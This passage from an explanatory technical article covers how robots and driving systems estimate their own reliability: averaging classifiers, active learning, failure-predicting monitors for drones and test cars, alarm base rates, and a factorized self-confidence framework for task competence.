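The correction leaves the road-sign results intact, because the fault affected only the most confident outputs. According to the correction, the averaging classifiers are still somewhat less overconfident, but the differences did not "make a tangible difference in decision making". These experiments therefore don't show that a Gaussian process makes a car safer.

The two simulated classifiers in the correction, each wrong 25% of the time, show why confident mistakes matter. Raising the penalty for missing an obstacle tenfold shrinks the range of outputs that mean "go" about tenfold. If the classifier with evenly spread mistakes also has evenly spread outputs, its misses become ten times rarer but each carries ten times the penalty, so the total penalty for misses doesn't fall. The classifier that errs only near 50% stops missing obstacles once the threshold drops below that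 region. Its remaining penalty comes from needless stops, which can't exceed 5,000 in a test with 5,000 clear scenes.

By this comparison, the support vector machines and LogitBoost were more overconfident than the simulated classifier with evenly spread mistakes. The Gaussian processes came closest to the simulated classifier that errs only near 50%.

The experiment also had too little data to test the classifier's smallest probabilities, and at high penalties the results depend on whether those are right. The largest test set had 8,000 pedestrians, far too few to check whether an output of one in a million is accurate.

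### Choosing what to ask a person

Uncertainty is also useful for deciding which images a person should label, which is called active learning. A bad choice wastes a label instead of causing a crash, and the method uses probabilities near 50%, not the extreme values that made the driving experiment fail.

Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues applied it to mapping the traffic lights of Paris in *Driven Learning for Driving*. They compared the informative vector machine, which keeps only the most informative part of its training data, with a support vector machine. After each batch of images, a classifier could request labels for up to 50 image windows with an entropy above 0.97, meaning a probability between about 40% and 60%.

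A classifier might pick examples that suit its own way of learning, so the researchers ran a cross-over test. They trained both classifiers on the same 400 windows, let each select up to 50 new ones, and then trained a fresh copy of both types on each selection. Over 100 repetitions, both types did better with the windows chosen by the informative vector machine. Its selection was more informative in general, which is better evidence for introspection than a higher score for one classifier.

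In a longer run of 11 rounds, the informative vector machine began with a lower F1 score than the support vector machine, but overtook it by the third round and stayed ahead. Selecting examples by entropy worked better than selecting them at random for both classifiers. The informative vector machine could also discard its least informative examples to keep the training set at 550 examples without losing accuracy, although Triebel and colleagues expect this to depend on the data.

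In a separate test on 11,000 windows, accepting only answers with an entropy below 0.5 would have kept about 6,000 correct answers and fewer than ten wrong ones. Almost half the windows would have needed another look. That may be acceptable when a person is checking a map in an office, but hardly in a moving car. Active learning also misses confident errors, because if the classifier is sure that a traffic light is background, the window's entropy stays below the threshold and nobody checks it.

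### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

A Gaussian process stores a number for every pair of training examples, which becomes impractical with large image collections. Modern robots mostly rely on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A Bayesian neural network applies the same averaging formula, treating each setting of the weights as one model. Engineers can't compute this average exactly, so they approximate it.

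Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested two approximations to a Bayesian neural network on household objects. Dropout switches off random units in the network, so each pass gives a slightly different answer. The Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights and draws new weights from it. They averaged 50 predictions with each method and measured how well uncertainty separated correct answers from answers about kinds of object the network had never seen. The AUC rose from 0.664 for the ordinary network to 0.783 with dropout. For separating correct answers from mistakes on known kinds of object, it rose only from 0.750 to 0.775.

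Feng and colleagues also used confidence to reduce hand labelling. They trained a Bayesian network and an ordinary one on synthetic images of industrial parts, then let each label real images when it was confident enough. The Bayesian network labelled about 1,600 images with 96% accuracy, while the ordinary one labelled about 1,000 with 93% accuracy. Adding these labels to a hand-labelled 3% of the data gave an accuracy of 72.5%, almost the same as the 72.8% from labelling all 30,000 images by hand.

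The results for household objects were weaker. Automatically labelling 3% of the images raised accuracy from 66.9% to 79.0%, while labelling the same number by hand raised it to 91.7%. The network had mostly labelled the kinds of object it already recognised well.

A more direct method, the deep ensemble, averages separately trained networks, but each network needs memory and computing time. In *GroupEnsemble*, a paper from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) argue that deep ensembles use too much memory to be practical for driving, and that dropout is too slow because it needs repeated passes. They used a detector that learns several groups of object searches during training and normally discards all but one. Keeping every group yields several sets of detections in a single pass and shows how uncertain the detector is about an object's position,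 which an ordinary confidence score doesn't measure. Combined with dropout, the method beat deep ensembles on several measures with a fraction of the computing resources. But the groups share most of one network, so an error in the shared part can affect them all.

### How averaging holds up when conditions change

Recent tests support averaging under distribution shift, but also show that it leaves much unsolved. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest tests, compared nine averaging methods on a program that identifies sleep stages from the electrical signals of mice. The researchers trained the program on ordinary mice and tested it on five other groups, which included mice with a different genotype, recordings from other laboratories, and rats. These shifts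 occurred naturally and several at a time, like the changes a robot meets.

The following table compares a single network with a deep ensemble of ten, for each of the two network designs. F1 is an average over the three stages, in percent. The last measure is the area under the curve of error rate against the share of cases accepted, and lower is better.

| Measure | First design: single → ensemble | Second design: single → ensemble |
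|---|---|---|
| F1 on familiar mice | 89.7 → 91.7 | 90.5 → 91.3 |
| F1 on shifted groups | 76.0 → 82.1 | 77.1 → 79.7 |
| AUC for detecting shifted recordings | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.75 → 0.81 |
| AUC for detecting faulty signals | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Area under the error curve on shifted groups | 0.054 → 0.027 | 0.055 → 0.036 |

Averaging helped more after the shift than before it, as the theory predicts. The fall in the last row matters most for introspection, because it means refusing the least certain cases removed more of the errors. Rescaling a single network's confidence barely helped. The ensembles were still about 10 percentage points worse on the shifted groups than on familiar mice.

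Faulty signals remained a serious weakness. The single network's AUC of 0.44 means it tended to be more certain about faulty stretches of signal than about sound ones. The ensemble did little better than chance. Some other averaging methods reached about 0.7, but none was best at everything. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that engineers should validate an uncertainty estimate for the particular decision it will support.

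An ensemble can fail when the input is more heavily damaged. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four methods on small photographs with severe artificial corruption. The deep ensemble did best, but it identified only 57.5% of the images correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. A planner that applied the stop-or-go rule to such probabilities would be using badly wrong numbers.

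In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) examined whether averaging is worthwhile for street scenes. They obtained several predictions from one network by using dropout, altered copies of the image or earlier video frames, and compared 39 configurations, including the plain network without averaging. The plain network was adequate for some purposes. Averaging brought large improvements under the right conditions, but results varied so much between data sets and network designs that success in one setting didn't guarantee success in another. Using earlier video frames, which a moving robot already has, often didn't help enough to justify the extra computation.

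The ranking of methods can also change with the amount of data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on small numerical data sets, drawing 50 random training sets of each size. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout was almost certainly better than a deep ensemble with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200. A robotics team with few examples of its own therefore can't rely on a ranking from a large public benchmark.

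### When a new object looks familiar

The argument for averaging assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training data, where plausible models disagree. How far away they lie depends on how the system measures distance. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, which training adjusts to separate the known classes. Grimmett and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee new classes will also be far from the training data. Two inputs with similar features may not be close by the kernel's measure, so it is hard for an engineer to predict which new objects will make the classifier uncertain.

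If a pedestrian detector's features record only outlines, a shop-window dummy with the same outline as a pedestrian in the training set is at distance zero from that pedestrian in feature space. Every model in the family must then give the two the same score. Averaging more models can't make the detector less confident about the dummy than about the person, because the features omit the information needed to distinguish them.

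Deep ensembles reveal an unfamiliar input only if their networks happen to respond differently to it, which engineers have to check by experiment. They don't measure the input's distance from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that the networks' disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs.

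Some newer methods restore the comparison. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes networks that feed their learned features into a Gaussian process and train those features to preserve distances between inputs. This keeps the network from mapping different inputs to the same point, but it doesn't determine which differences should count. According to Li and colleagues, only a few of a network's features are typically useful for detecting a given kind of new object, and the best measure of distance depends on the object. A network usually can't identify those features without examples of the unfamiliar objects, which its designers don't have.

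## Learning to predict one's own failures

When every model makes the same error, averaging over them can't reveal it, but a separately trained monitor can if similar errors have been recorded before. Engineers run the base system, record when it succeeds and when it fails, and train a second program to tell the two apart. The records count confident mistakes as failures too, so the monitor doesn't rely on the base system's own confidence. Kuhn's Munich doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), presents such monitors as a complement to uncertainty estimates because they can learn from failures that those estimates missed.

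### From recorded failures to an alarm

Training a monitor requires labels, which must come from a reference more reliable than the base system. Inspecting each case by hand takes too long for tens of thousands of images, so researchers have instead used other sensors, later data and human drivers as the reference.

Daftry and colleagues needed labels for a drone that judged distances with a single moving camera. On data-collection flights they added a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. For each image, the planner sorted possible flight paths into clear and blocked twice, once with each camera's distances. The label was the share of paths sorted correctly with the single camera's distances, taking the stereo result as the truth. An error in distance therefore didn't count as a failure unless it changed whether a path was sorted as clear or blocked.

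Gurău and colleagues judged a camera-based pedestrian detector against a laser-based one, which is unaffected by changes in lighting. They tested whether the laser was a good reference on a data set with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians. Scoring the camera detector against the laser gave much the same results as scoring it against the hand labels, though the laser missed some people the camera found.

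Rabiee and Biswas suggest fitting only a few robots in a fleet with an expensive laser scanner and using the errors those robots record to train the monitor for the whole fleet. A robot's estimate of where it was a moment ago improves as more images arrive, so the revised estimate can also serve as a reference for finding errors in the original.

Kuhn collected examples of failure from test drives of BMW's prototype self-driving cars. Each example covered the seconds before the safety driver took control or the car's safety system handed control to the driver. Test drives need a safety driver anyway, so collecting these labels took almost no extra work.

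Engineers then choose the monitor's input. A monitor that uses raw sensor data works with any base system and can give a warning before that system finishes its calculation. If the base system is a neural network, its internal activity carries more information about how it reached an answer, but using this activity requires access to the network. The base system's output, such as a planned path, can also be informative.

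The monitor may output a single failure score, a probability for each type of failure, or a map of where in the image errors are likely. Engineers turn a score into an alarm by setting a threshold above which the robot switches to its fallback. Daftry and colleagues set it at 0.5. Kuhn lowered the threshold for one of his monitors to 0.45 because he considered a missed failure more dangerous than a false alarm.

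A network usually makes fewer mistakes on the images it was trained on than on new ones, so training the monitor on those same images can give it a misleading picture of the network's errors. Holding back some images for the monitor solves this but leaves fewer for training the base system. Kuhn suggests an even split when there are plenty of labelled images. When there are few, he would use the same images for both, reasoning that a network that still makes mistakes on an image after repeated training on it will probably make mistakes on similar ones later.

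### Warnings early enough to act on

The drone experiment dates from 2016, and the driving studies from 2017 and 2022. Their figures measure what monitors added to the perception systems of the time and aren't estimates for a car on the road in 2026.

The drone's monitor had two branches. One received a single image, and the other received the apparent motion of each point between successive images, which helps identify sudden rotations. Daftry and colleagues trained the monitor on 50,000 images from forests in summer and winter, and kept 10,000 from separate stretches of flight for validation. When the failure score passed the threshold, the drone stopped following its plan and shifted position for three seconds without turning, to get a better view.

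With the monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres per second. It flew less far without the monitor, and the difference was greatest among dense trees. The monitor raised alarms in situations where errors were plausible, such as overexposed images, fast rotations and open ground, which was absent from the training data. But the drone carried no reference sensor on these flights, so the researchers couldn't count the false alarms. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the alarms' timing from the effect of the manoeuvre they triggered. A test in which the drone shifted position at random moments would have helped separate the two.

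A slow drone can react at once, but a person in a self-driving car may be looking away from the road when they need to take over. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that drivers can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. To be useful for such handovers, a monitor has to predict failures well before they happen.

Kuhn collected 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. A disengagement is the moment when a car's automated driving ends and a human takes over. He took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches of uneventful driving. He trained three monitors, each with a different input, and averaged the failure probabilities they predicted. The following table gives the results on held-out recordings, half of which ended in a disengagement.

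| Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The car's motion (speed, steering angle, acceleration and rotation) | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| The paths the car planned to take | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Front camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three combined | 89.1% | 0.956 |

Each monitor needed three seconds of data, so its first prediction came seven seconds before the disengagement. At that point the combined monitor predicted over 86% of the failures and raised false alarms in under 15% of the uneventful stretches. Each prediction took about 70 milliseconds, fast enough to make ten a second.

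The motion-based monitor tended to miss failures at higher speeds and to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly without trouble, which suggests that it had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. The disengagements used as labels show only that the driver or the safety system judged the situation unsafe, not that the car would have crashed. Seven seconds of warning is also less than half the time that a distracted driver may need to take over.

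A warning based on location can come much earlier. Gurău and colleagues drove the same route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres and recording 70,000 images. For each place they counted the pedestrian detector's correct detections, *k*, and all its recorded outcomes, *n*, including false detections and missed pedestrians. They began by assuming that every value of the detector's true success rate there, *θ*, was equally likely. The belief about *θ* after *n* outcomes is then a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, which narrows as evidence accumulates.

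The designer chooses a required success rate, *τ*. Let *q* be the probability that *θ* is below *τ*. The car decides whether to offer autonomy using the same expected-loss rule as in the choice between stop and go. The two possible errors are now a wrong offer and a needless refusal. If they are equally bad, the car offers autonomy when *q* is below 50%. If a wrong offer is three times as bad as a needless refusal, *q* must be below 25%.

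Suppose the required rate is 60% and the detector has been right three times out of four at some junction. Then *q* is 34%, so the car offers autonomy under equal losses but not under the stricter rule. With the same 75% success rate over a longer record, 12 times out of 16, *q* falls to 13% and the car offers autonomy under both rules.

The researchers tested two versions. One used all past results from nearby, so it could plan handovers before the journey began. The other used only nearby past images that resembled the current view, so a night drive, for example, would draw on earlier night drives. For an equal share of autonomous driving, the second version made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

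With the older of two detectors and a required rate of 60%, the appearance-based version offered autonomy in 41% of images, including 12% of all images in which the detector had made at least one mistake. Tripling the penalty for a wrong offer reduced these figures to 24% and 6%. Even then, the detector made mistakes in about a quarter of the images in which the car would have driven itself, compared with about 43% of all images. Some of these apparent mistakes were probably correct detections of pedestrians whom the laser had missed.

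The decisions also changed too often to be practical. In one setting, the car travelled an average of one metre between switches, which takes 0.07 seconds at 50 km/h, too fast for any driver to follow. Gurău and colleagues left the stability of the predictions to future work.

### Predicting the size of an error

A monitor's predictions can be used to weight data as well as to trigger a fallback. Rabiee and Biswas applied a monitor to software that works out a robot's position by tracking recognisable points, such as the corner of a window, from one image to the next. The monitor predicted how large the error would be for points in each part of the image, and the software gave less weight to the unreliable ones. The monitor learned from the robot's own data that points on reflections, in glare and on the robot's moving shadow were unreliable, so nobody had to list the causes of error in advance.

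In tests on a university campus, the monitor increased the average distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and reduced the error in measured movement from 9.2% to 5.9%. On an easier public data set of street scenes, the average movement error was 0.77% with or without the monitor. On two simulated routes, the monitor made tracking failures more frequent. During fast turns, it rejected unreliable points when there were too few others to replace them.

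Rabiee and Biswas also compared a monitor with an ensemble, which averages three networks. Both had to predict when a neural network would misjudge depth in simulated street scenes by more than one metre. The ensemble did slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.72 to the monitor's 0.69. In a neighbourhood that neither had been trained on, the gap widened to 0.72 against 0.65. However, the monitor took only 17 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 245 for the ensemble, and used less than a tenth of the memory. Its probabilities also matched the actual errors better. For a robot with little computing power, these advantages may outweigh the somewhat lower F1 score.

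*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) uses such error predictions to choose routes. The robot's map is a network of places joined by path segments, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. One program identifies the parts of an image likely to cause perception errors, and another estimates how likely those errors are to make navigation fail. If a direct path takes 60 seconds but has a 20% chance of a failure that takes 600 seconds to recover from, its expected time is 60 + 0.2 × 600 = 180 seconds, so a safe detour of 120 seconds is better.

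The robot updates the failure probability of a segment each time it passes. For a given type of failure, the update can be written in terms of odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

new odds = old odds × (odds suggested by the new images / odds assumed at the start)

If the robot initially assumes a 1% chance of failure and its images suggest 20%, the estimate rises to 20%. If the images from the next pass also suggest 20%, the estimate rises to 86%, because the formula treats the second pass as independent evidence. That is reasonable if the passes differ. But if the same harmless reflection causes the same monitor error both times, the robot counts that error twice and may avoid a good path.

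A robot that predicts its own perception errors can learn to avoid a bad path without first failing on it. Rabiee and colleagues report over 80% fewer navigation failures with this approach than with earlier planners that tracked the robot's competence but didn't predict perception errors.

Error predictions can also help combine data from different sensors. Kuhn trained a monitor for each sensor on a car and gave more weight to the sensors with a lower predicted chance of failure, which improved an object detector's performance by 4.6%.

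### Four families of monitor

The four groups of monitor in the review by Yatbaz and colleagues differ in what triggers an alarm and in where they are weak.

| Family | Reason for an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The base system's confidence, often after correction, is low | The confidence may be unrealistic |
| Estimated performance | A second program predicts low accuracy for this input | It needs its own training and computing time |
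| Inconsistency | Sensors or algorithms that should agree do not | No alarm if all of them make the same mistake |
| Past experience | The base system did badly in similar cases, or its internal activity is unlike anything on record | Stored records take up space and can go out of date |

The confidence family largely overlaps with uncertainty estimation. The monitors of Kuhn and of Daftry and colleagues estimate performance, and the place records of Gurău and colleagues belong to the past-experience family. Another method in that family stores which parts of a neural network were active for the training images of each class and rejects an answer if the current pattern differs too much from the stored ones.

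One system can combine the families. Rabiee and Biswas use inconsistencies between sensors to create training labels, but once deployed, their monitor predicts errors from the camera image alone, so the robot can do without the expensive sensor.

Monitors based on inconsistency can work without any record of failures because they treat disagreement as a warning. Kuhn describes an earlier system that compared Tesla's Autopilot with a separately trained steering network and used their disagreements to predict disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

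A robot can also compare its own observations over time. In November 2026, MIT News' *How Do You Teach a Robot It Might Be Wrong?* reported on UQ-DAAAM, a system that compares descriptions of the same object from different viewpoints to describe it more accurately. If a robot describes an object as a suitcase from the front and a toolbox from the side, at least one description must be wrong, and the robot can tell this without knowing what the object is. Comparing viewpoints suits a moving robot, which gets new views as it works. But if a toolbox looks like a suitcase from every side, the descriptions will agree and the robot will miss the error.

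### How many alarms are right

Because failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose the base system fails in 1% of frames, and the monitor catches 90% of those failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good frames. Out of 10,000 frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Base system succeeds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
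| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about 0.1% of the frames without one are failures. At ten frames a second, the 10,000 frames last about 17 minutes, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. That rate might be tolerable if the robot responds by taking another picture, but not if it hands control to a driver.

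Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of good frames would raise it to 48%. When failures are this rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of an alarm far more than catching more failures does, although catching more failures may still matter more for safety.

Kuhn tested his monitor on recordings, half of which ended in a disengagement, so its 89.1% accuracy doesn't show how often an alarm would be correct in ordinary driving. If only 1% of driving time came shortly before a disengagement, and a monitor caught 86% of failures and raised false alarms 15% of the time, about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

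Training on equal numbers of failures and successes also distorts the failure score if failures are rarer in practice. If a score of 90% is accurate when half the cases are failures, it corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. When only 1% of cases are failures, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A planner that weighs probabilities against losses needs the corrected probability.

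Averaging over several frames can remove brief false alarms. Kuhn averaged each monitor's predictions over about three seconds, which made the results steadier and usually more accurate. But with averaging, a sudden, real danger takes longer to push the result above the threshold.

### Rare failures, shared blind spots and updates

A better base system produces fewer failures to learn from. Kuhn needed a fleet of cars and months of driving to collect his 2,549 examples. Rabiee and colleagues consider it impractical to train a monitor to predict navigation failures directly from images, because with so few examples it would memorise them instead of learning general signs of danger. They therefore first train a program on perception errors, which are common, and then use the scarce navigation failures to learn which of those errors matter.

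A robot can also learn from small errors how to avoid large ones. The campus robot often misjudged points on its own shadow without losing track of its position, because the scene contained enough reliable points. Learning from these harmless cases helped prevent the serious failures that occur when most of the points lie on the shadow. This works only if serious failures develop from smaller errors of the same kind. Some failures are not preceded by such errors, and Kuhn points out that the moment when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road can be entirely unpredictable.

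A monitor can also share the base system's blind spots, especially if both are neural networks that use the same camera image. Rabiee and Biswas reply, much like Daftry and colleagues, that recognising a difficult image is easier than interpreting it. This is a good answer for images that contain too little information, but a much weaker one for a clear image of an unfamiliar object, which may look unproblematic to both networks. Rabiee and Biswas accept that their monitor is prone to errors on inputs unlike its training data. To make such inputs less common, they rely on collecting data wherever the robots work.

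The reference used for labelling can also have blind spots. If a camera and a laser both fail to detect a glass door, their results agree and the example is labelled a success. The monitor then learns to treat glass doors as safe. Using a different type of sensor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, which matters if a safety case treats the monitor as independent protection.

A monitor reflects the base system as it was when engineers collected the records. If an update stops a pedestrian detector from mistaking a bicycle rack for a person, an old place record will still count against autonomy there. If the update introduces a new error elsewhere, the old record will give no warning of it. Rabiee and Biswas say the monitor must be retrained after each change, though they expect small updates to need only a little extra training.

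How much work retraining takes depends on where the labels came from. A team that has kept its camera images and laser data can run the new detector on them and find its errors without any new driving. Disengagements are harder to replace, because the updated car might have braked earlier or taken a different path, and the old recordings can't show whether the driver would still have stepped in. The team has to send the cars out again, and the more the update has improved the driving, the longer it will take to collect enough failures.

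## Assessing competence for a whole task

Most of the monitors described so far assess a perception system, which isn't enough for a person to decide whether to give the robot the job. That decision also depends on the robot's plan, its model of the world, its hardware and how hard the job is.

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a network of roads while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give clues to where the gang is. Even if every reading is right, the truck may fail because its planner had too little time to find a good route, because the gang has changed its habits, or because every route leads past the gang. A human supervisor, who doesn't know how the software works, has to approve or cancel each delivery before it starts, and the truck's self-assessment should help with that choice.

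The Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework splits the assessment into five factors. Each compares some part of the robot's decision-making with a standard set by a person.

| Factor | What it takes in | Calculation | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Simulated runs of the plan and a minimum acceptable result | Weighs results above the minimum against results below it | A task that is too hard even with a good plan |
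| Solver quality | Results from the robot's planner and from a slower, trusted planner | Measures how far apart the two sets of results are | A planner with too little time or foresight |
| Model quality | The model's predictions and the robot's observations | Tests how likely the observations would be if the model were right | A world that behaves differently from the model |
| Alignment with the user's intent | The user's wishes and the robot's version of the task | Partial methods only | A misunderstood or incomplete task |
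| Past experience | Records of earlier runs, including those of other robots | No worked-out formula | Problems that the model leaves out |

Israelsen and colleagues work out only outcome assessment and solver quality in full.

### Scoring the likely outcomes

The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and a reward for every step. In the basic version, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 when it arrives. The planner looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) with the highest expected total reward.

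An expected reward is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the bad runs are. To find out, the robot simulates its policy many times and records the result *z* of each run. The person assessing the robot chooses *z*\*, the lowest acceptable result. Let *U* be the average amount by which runs exceed *z*\*, counting runs that fall short as zero. Let *L* be the average shortfall, counting runs that reach *z*\* as zero. Then

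outcome score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the surpluses and shortfalls balance. Since *U* − *L* is the average margin over *z*\*, two tasks with the same average result have the same numerator. Their scores can differ only because of the denominator, which grows with the spread of the results.

Take two invented deliveries with a deadline, each 10 minutes early on average:

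| | Delivery A | Delivery B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | Half 25 minutes early, half 5 minutes late | 90% 20 minutes early, 10% 80 minutes late |
| *U* | 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| *L* | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 |
| Outcome score | 10 / 15 = 0.67 | 10 / 26 = 0.38 |
| Chance of being on time | 50% | 90% |

The score favours A because its late runs are only slightly late. A supervisor who cares only about meeting the deadline would choose B. For yes-or-no outcomes such as meeting a deadline, Israelsen and colleagues recommend a different version of the measure, the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B. The two versions rank the deliveries in opposite orders, so someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome before the robot can report its confidence.

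The score also stays the same if every margin is multiplied by the same factor. If the margins in delivery A were ten times as large, so that half the runs came 50 minutes late, the score would still be 0.67. A robot that is certain to meet the standard gets a 1 even if it does so by only a minute.

A low outcome score doesn't necessarily mean that the robot planned badly. In one example, Israelsen and colleagues simulated an optimal policy for the truck 10,000 times. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, so the score was negative, although no policy would have had a higher expected reward. In another example, the road network offered several escape routes, but the planner stopped before finding a good policy. Every simulated run ended with a negative reward, so the score was −1. A supervisor who saw only that score might conclude that the roads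 were too dangerous, when the planner only needed more time.

### Checking the planner

Solver quality can distinguish these two cases. Israelsen and colleagues compare the robot's policy with that of a trusted planner that uses more time or computing power than the robot has on board. The ideal comparison would be with the best possible policy, but if the robot had that policy, it would use it.

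The robot can't run the trusted planner during a job, so it needs a prediction of how that planner would have done. The researchers ran the trusted planner on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained two neural networks on the results. One predicts the trusted planner's average reward on a new task, and the other predicts the spread. The robot then simulates its own policy and compares the two sets of rewards:

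*M* = ± √(gap between the averages / range of rewards) × *H*

solver score = 2 / (1 + e^(−5*M*))

*H* is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two distributions of rewards are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the training data. *M* is positive if the robot's own planner does better, and a score of 1 means that the two planners are equally good. (The 2024 paper prints the opposite sign and divides by 5 instead of multiplying, which doesn't fit its own results.)

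The result depends heavily on the range. In one artificial example, a planner that earned less than the trusted one scored 0.667 with a range of 5, 0.215 with a range of 0.5 and 0.002 with a range of 0.05, although neither planner's rewards changed. The same planner can therefore appear slightly worse or hopeless, depending on which other tasks the designers included in the training data.

The truck's planner simulates possible moves a fixed number of steps ahead. On a network with 13 intersections, a planner that looked 10 steps ahead scored 1.01, about as good as the trusted planner. On a network with 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, the 10-step planner scored only 0.43. A robot that had performed well in a small town would therefore have good reason to turn down work in a larger one, even if its sensors worked equally well in both.

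Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked between 4 and 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that these planners looked far enough ahead to detect danger, which made the truck hesitate, but not far enough to find a way past it. Designers therefore can't assume that more computation makes a planner better.

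### Checking the model and the task

Both scores rely on simulation, so they are only as good as the robot's model of the world. Israelsen and colleagues propose testing the model by asking how likely the records of real runs would be if the model were right, but a robot in a new place has no such records.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) describe a robot that checks its model while driving. It uses the surprise index, which is the total probability, under the model, of all observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 10.5 metres, the index is 0.62. If it is at 8 metres, the index is 0.05, which suggests that something missing from the model has slowed it down. The robot calculates an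 index for each quantity it tracks and uses the lowest as its model-quality score.

Conlon and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot, first in simulation and then in a laboratory, with 20 runs in each of three conditions. In the laboratory, it drove over sandbags that its model included, over sandbags that its model left out, or towards a cardboard box that suddenly blocked the way. The score was significantly lower in the two conditions that the model hadn't predicted.

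Alignment with the user's intent is harder to measure. Israelsen and colleagues divide it into correctness, which is whether the robot ranks outcomes as the user would, and coverage, which is whether the robot's version of the task includes everything that matters to the user. Researchers have methods for testing correctness when the rest of the model is right, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for testing coverage. If a customer wants the truck to avoid potholes and the model doesn't include them, the truck can score well on outcomes, planning and prediction and still do the job wrong.

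Past experience could reveal some of these omissions. If fuel became expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush instead. Another company's truck might already have been ambushed this way, and its records could lower the first truck's confidence before it set out. Israelsen and colleagues describe what the past-experience factor should do but not how to calculate it.

### Why the factors don't yet add up to one score

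A supervisor deciding whether to trust the robot with a task might prefer a single combined score. The framework allows for one, but Israelsen and colleagues give no rule for calculating it. The individual scores also have different ranges: −1 to 1 for the outcome score, 0 to 2 for the solver score and 0 to 1 for the model-quality score.

The factor scores are easy to put on a common scale but harder to combine, because they depend on one another. The outcome score is meaningful only if the solver is good, and both the outcome and solver scores are meaningful only if the model is right. If model quality scores 0.1 and the other four factors score 0.9, the average is still 0.74, even though the robot calculated two of the high scores with a model that doesn't match the world. Using the lowest score instead would prevent this, but the robot would then always rate itself unfit to attempt a new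 job, because it has no experience of that job.

A justified rule would need evidence of how different combinations of scores relate to success on real tasks. Cao, Gautam and colleagues find in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* that there is not yet a systematic way to identify all the factors, assess them accurately and combine them.

Researchers can at least check individual forecasts against results, for example with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the truck predicts an 80% chance of success, the squared difference is 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. A low score shows that the robot forecasts well, even if it performs badly. For example, a truck that correctly predicts its capture every time scores close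 to 0.

### Checking the assumptions behind the software

Cao and colleagues take a different approach, called assumption-alignment tracking, which Gautam, Whiting and colleagues introduced in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. Every decision-making program relies on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. A path planner may assume that nothing else moves, and a motor controller may assume that the robot drives straight when told to. Designers list these assumptions and write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each one while the robot works. They also add a few progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered.

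A broken assumption doesn't always cause a failure, so the robot learns from past runs how much each pattern of violations matters. It predicts its finishing time as

total time = time so far + planned time left × *η*

The planned time left is the time the robot would need if all its assumptions held. The factor *η* is the ratio of actual to planned time left at similar moments in past runs. In the navigation study, the robot looked up the 15 past moments whose checker results were most like the current ones, and gave more weight to the closest matches.

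For a simplified example with three matches, say a robot has been driving for 60 seconds, plans to need 80 more and has a limit of 220:

| Match | Weight | *η* | Predicted total time | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
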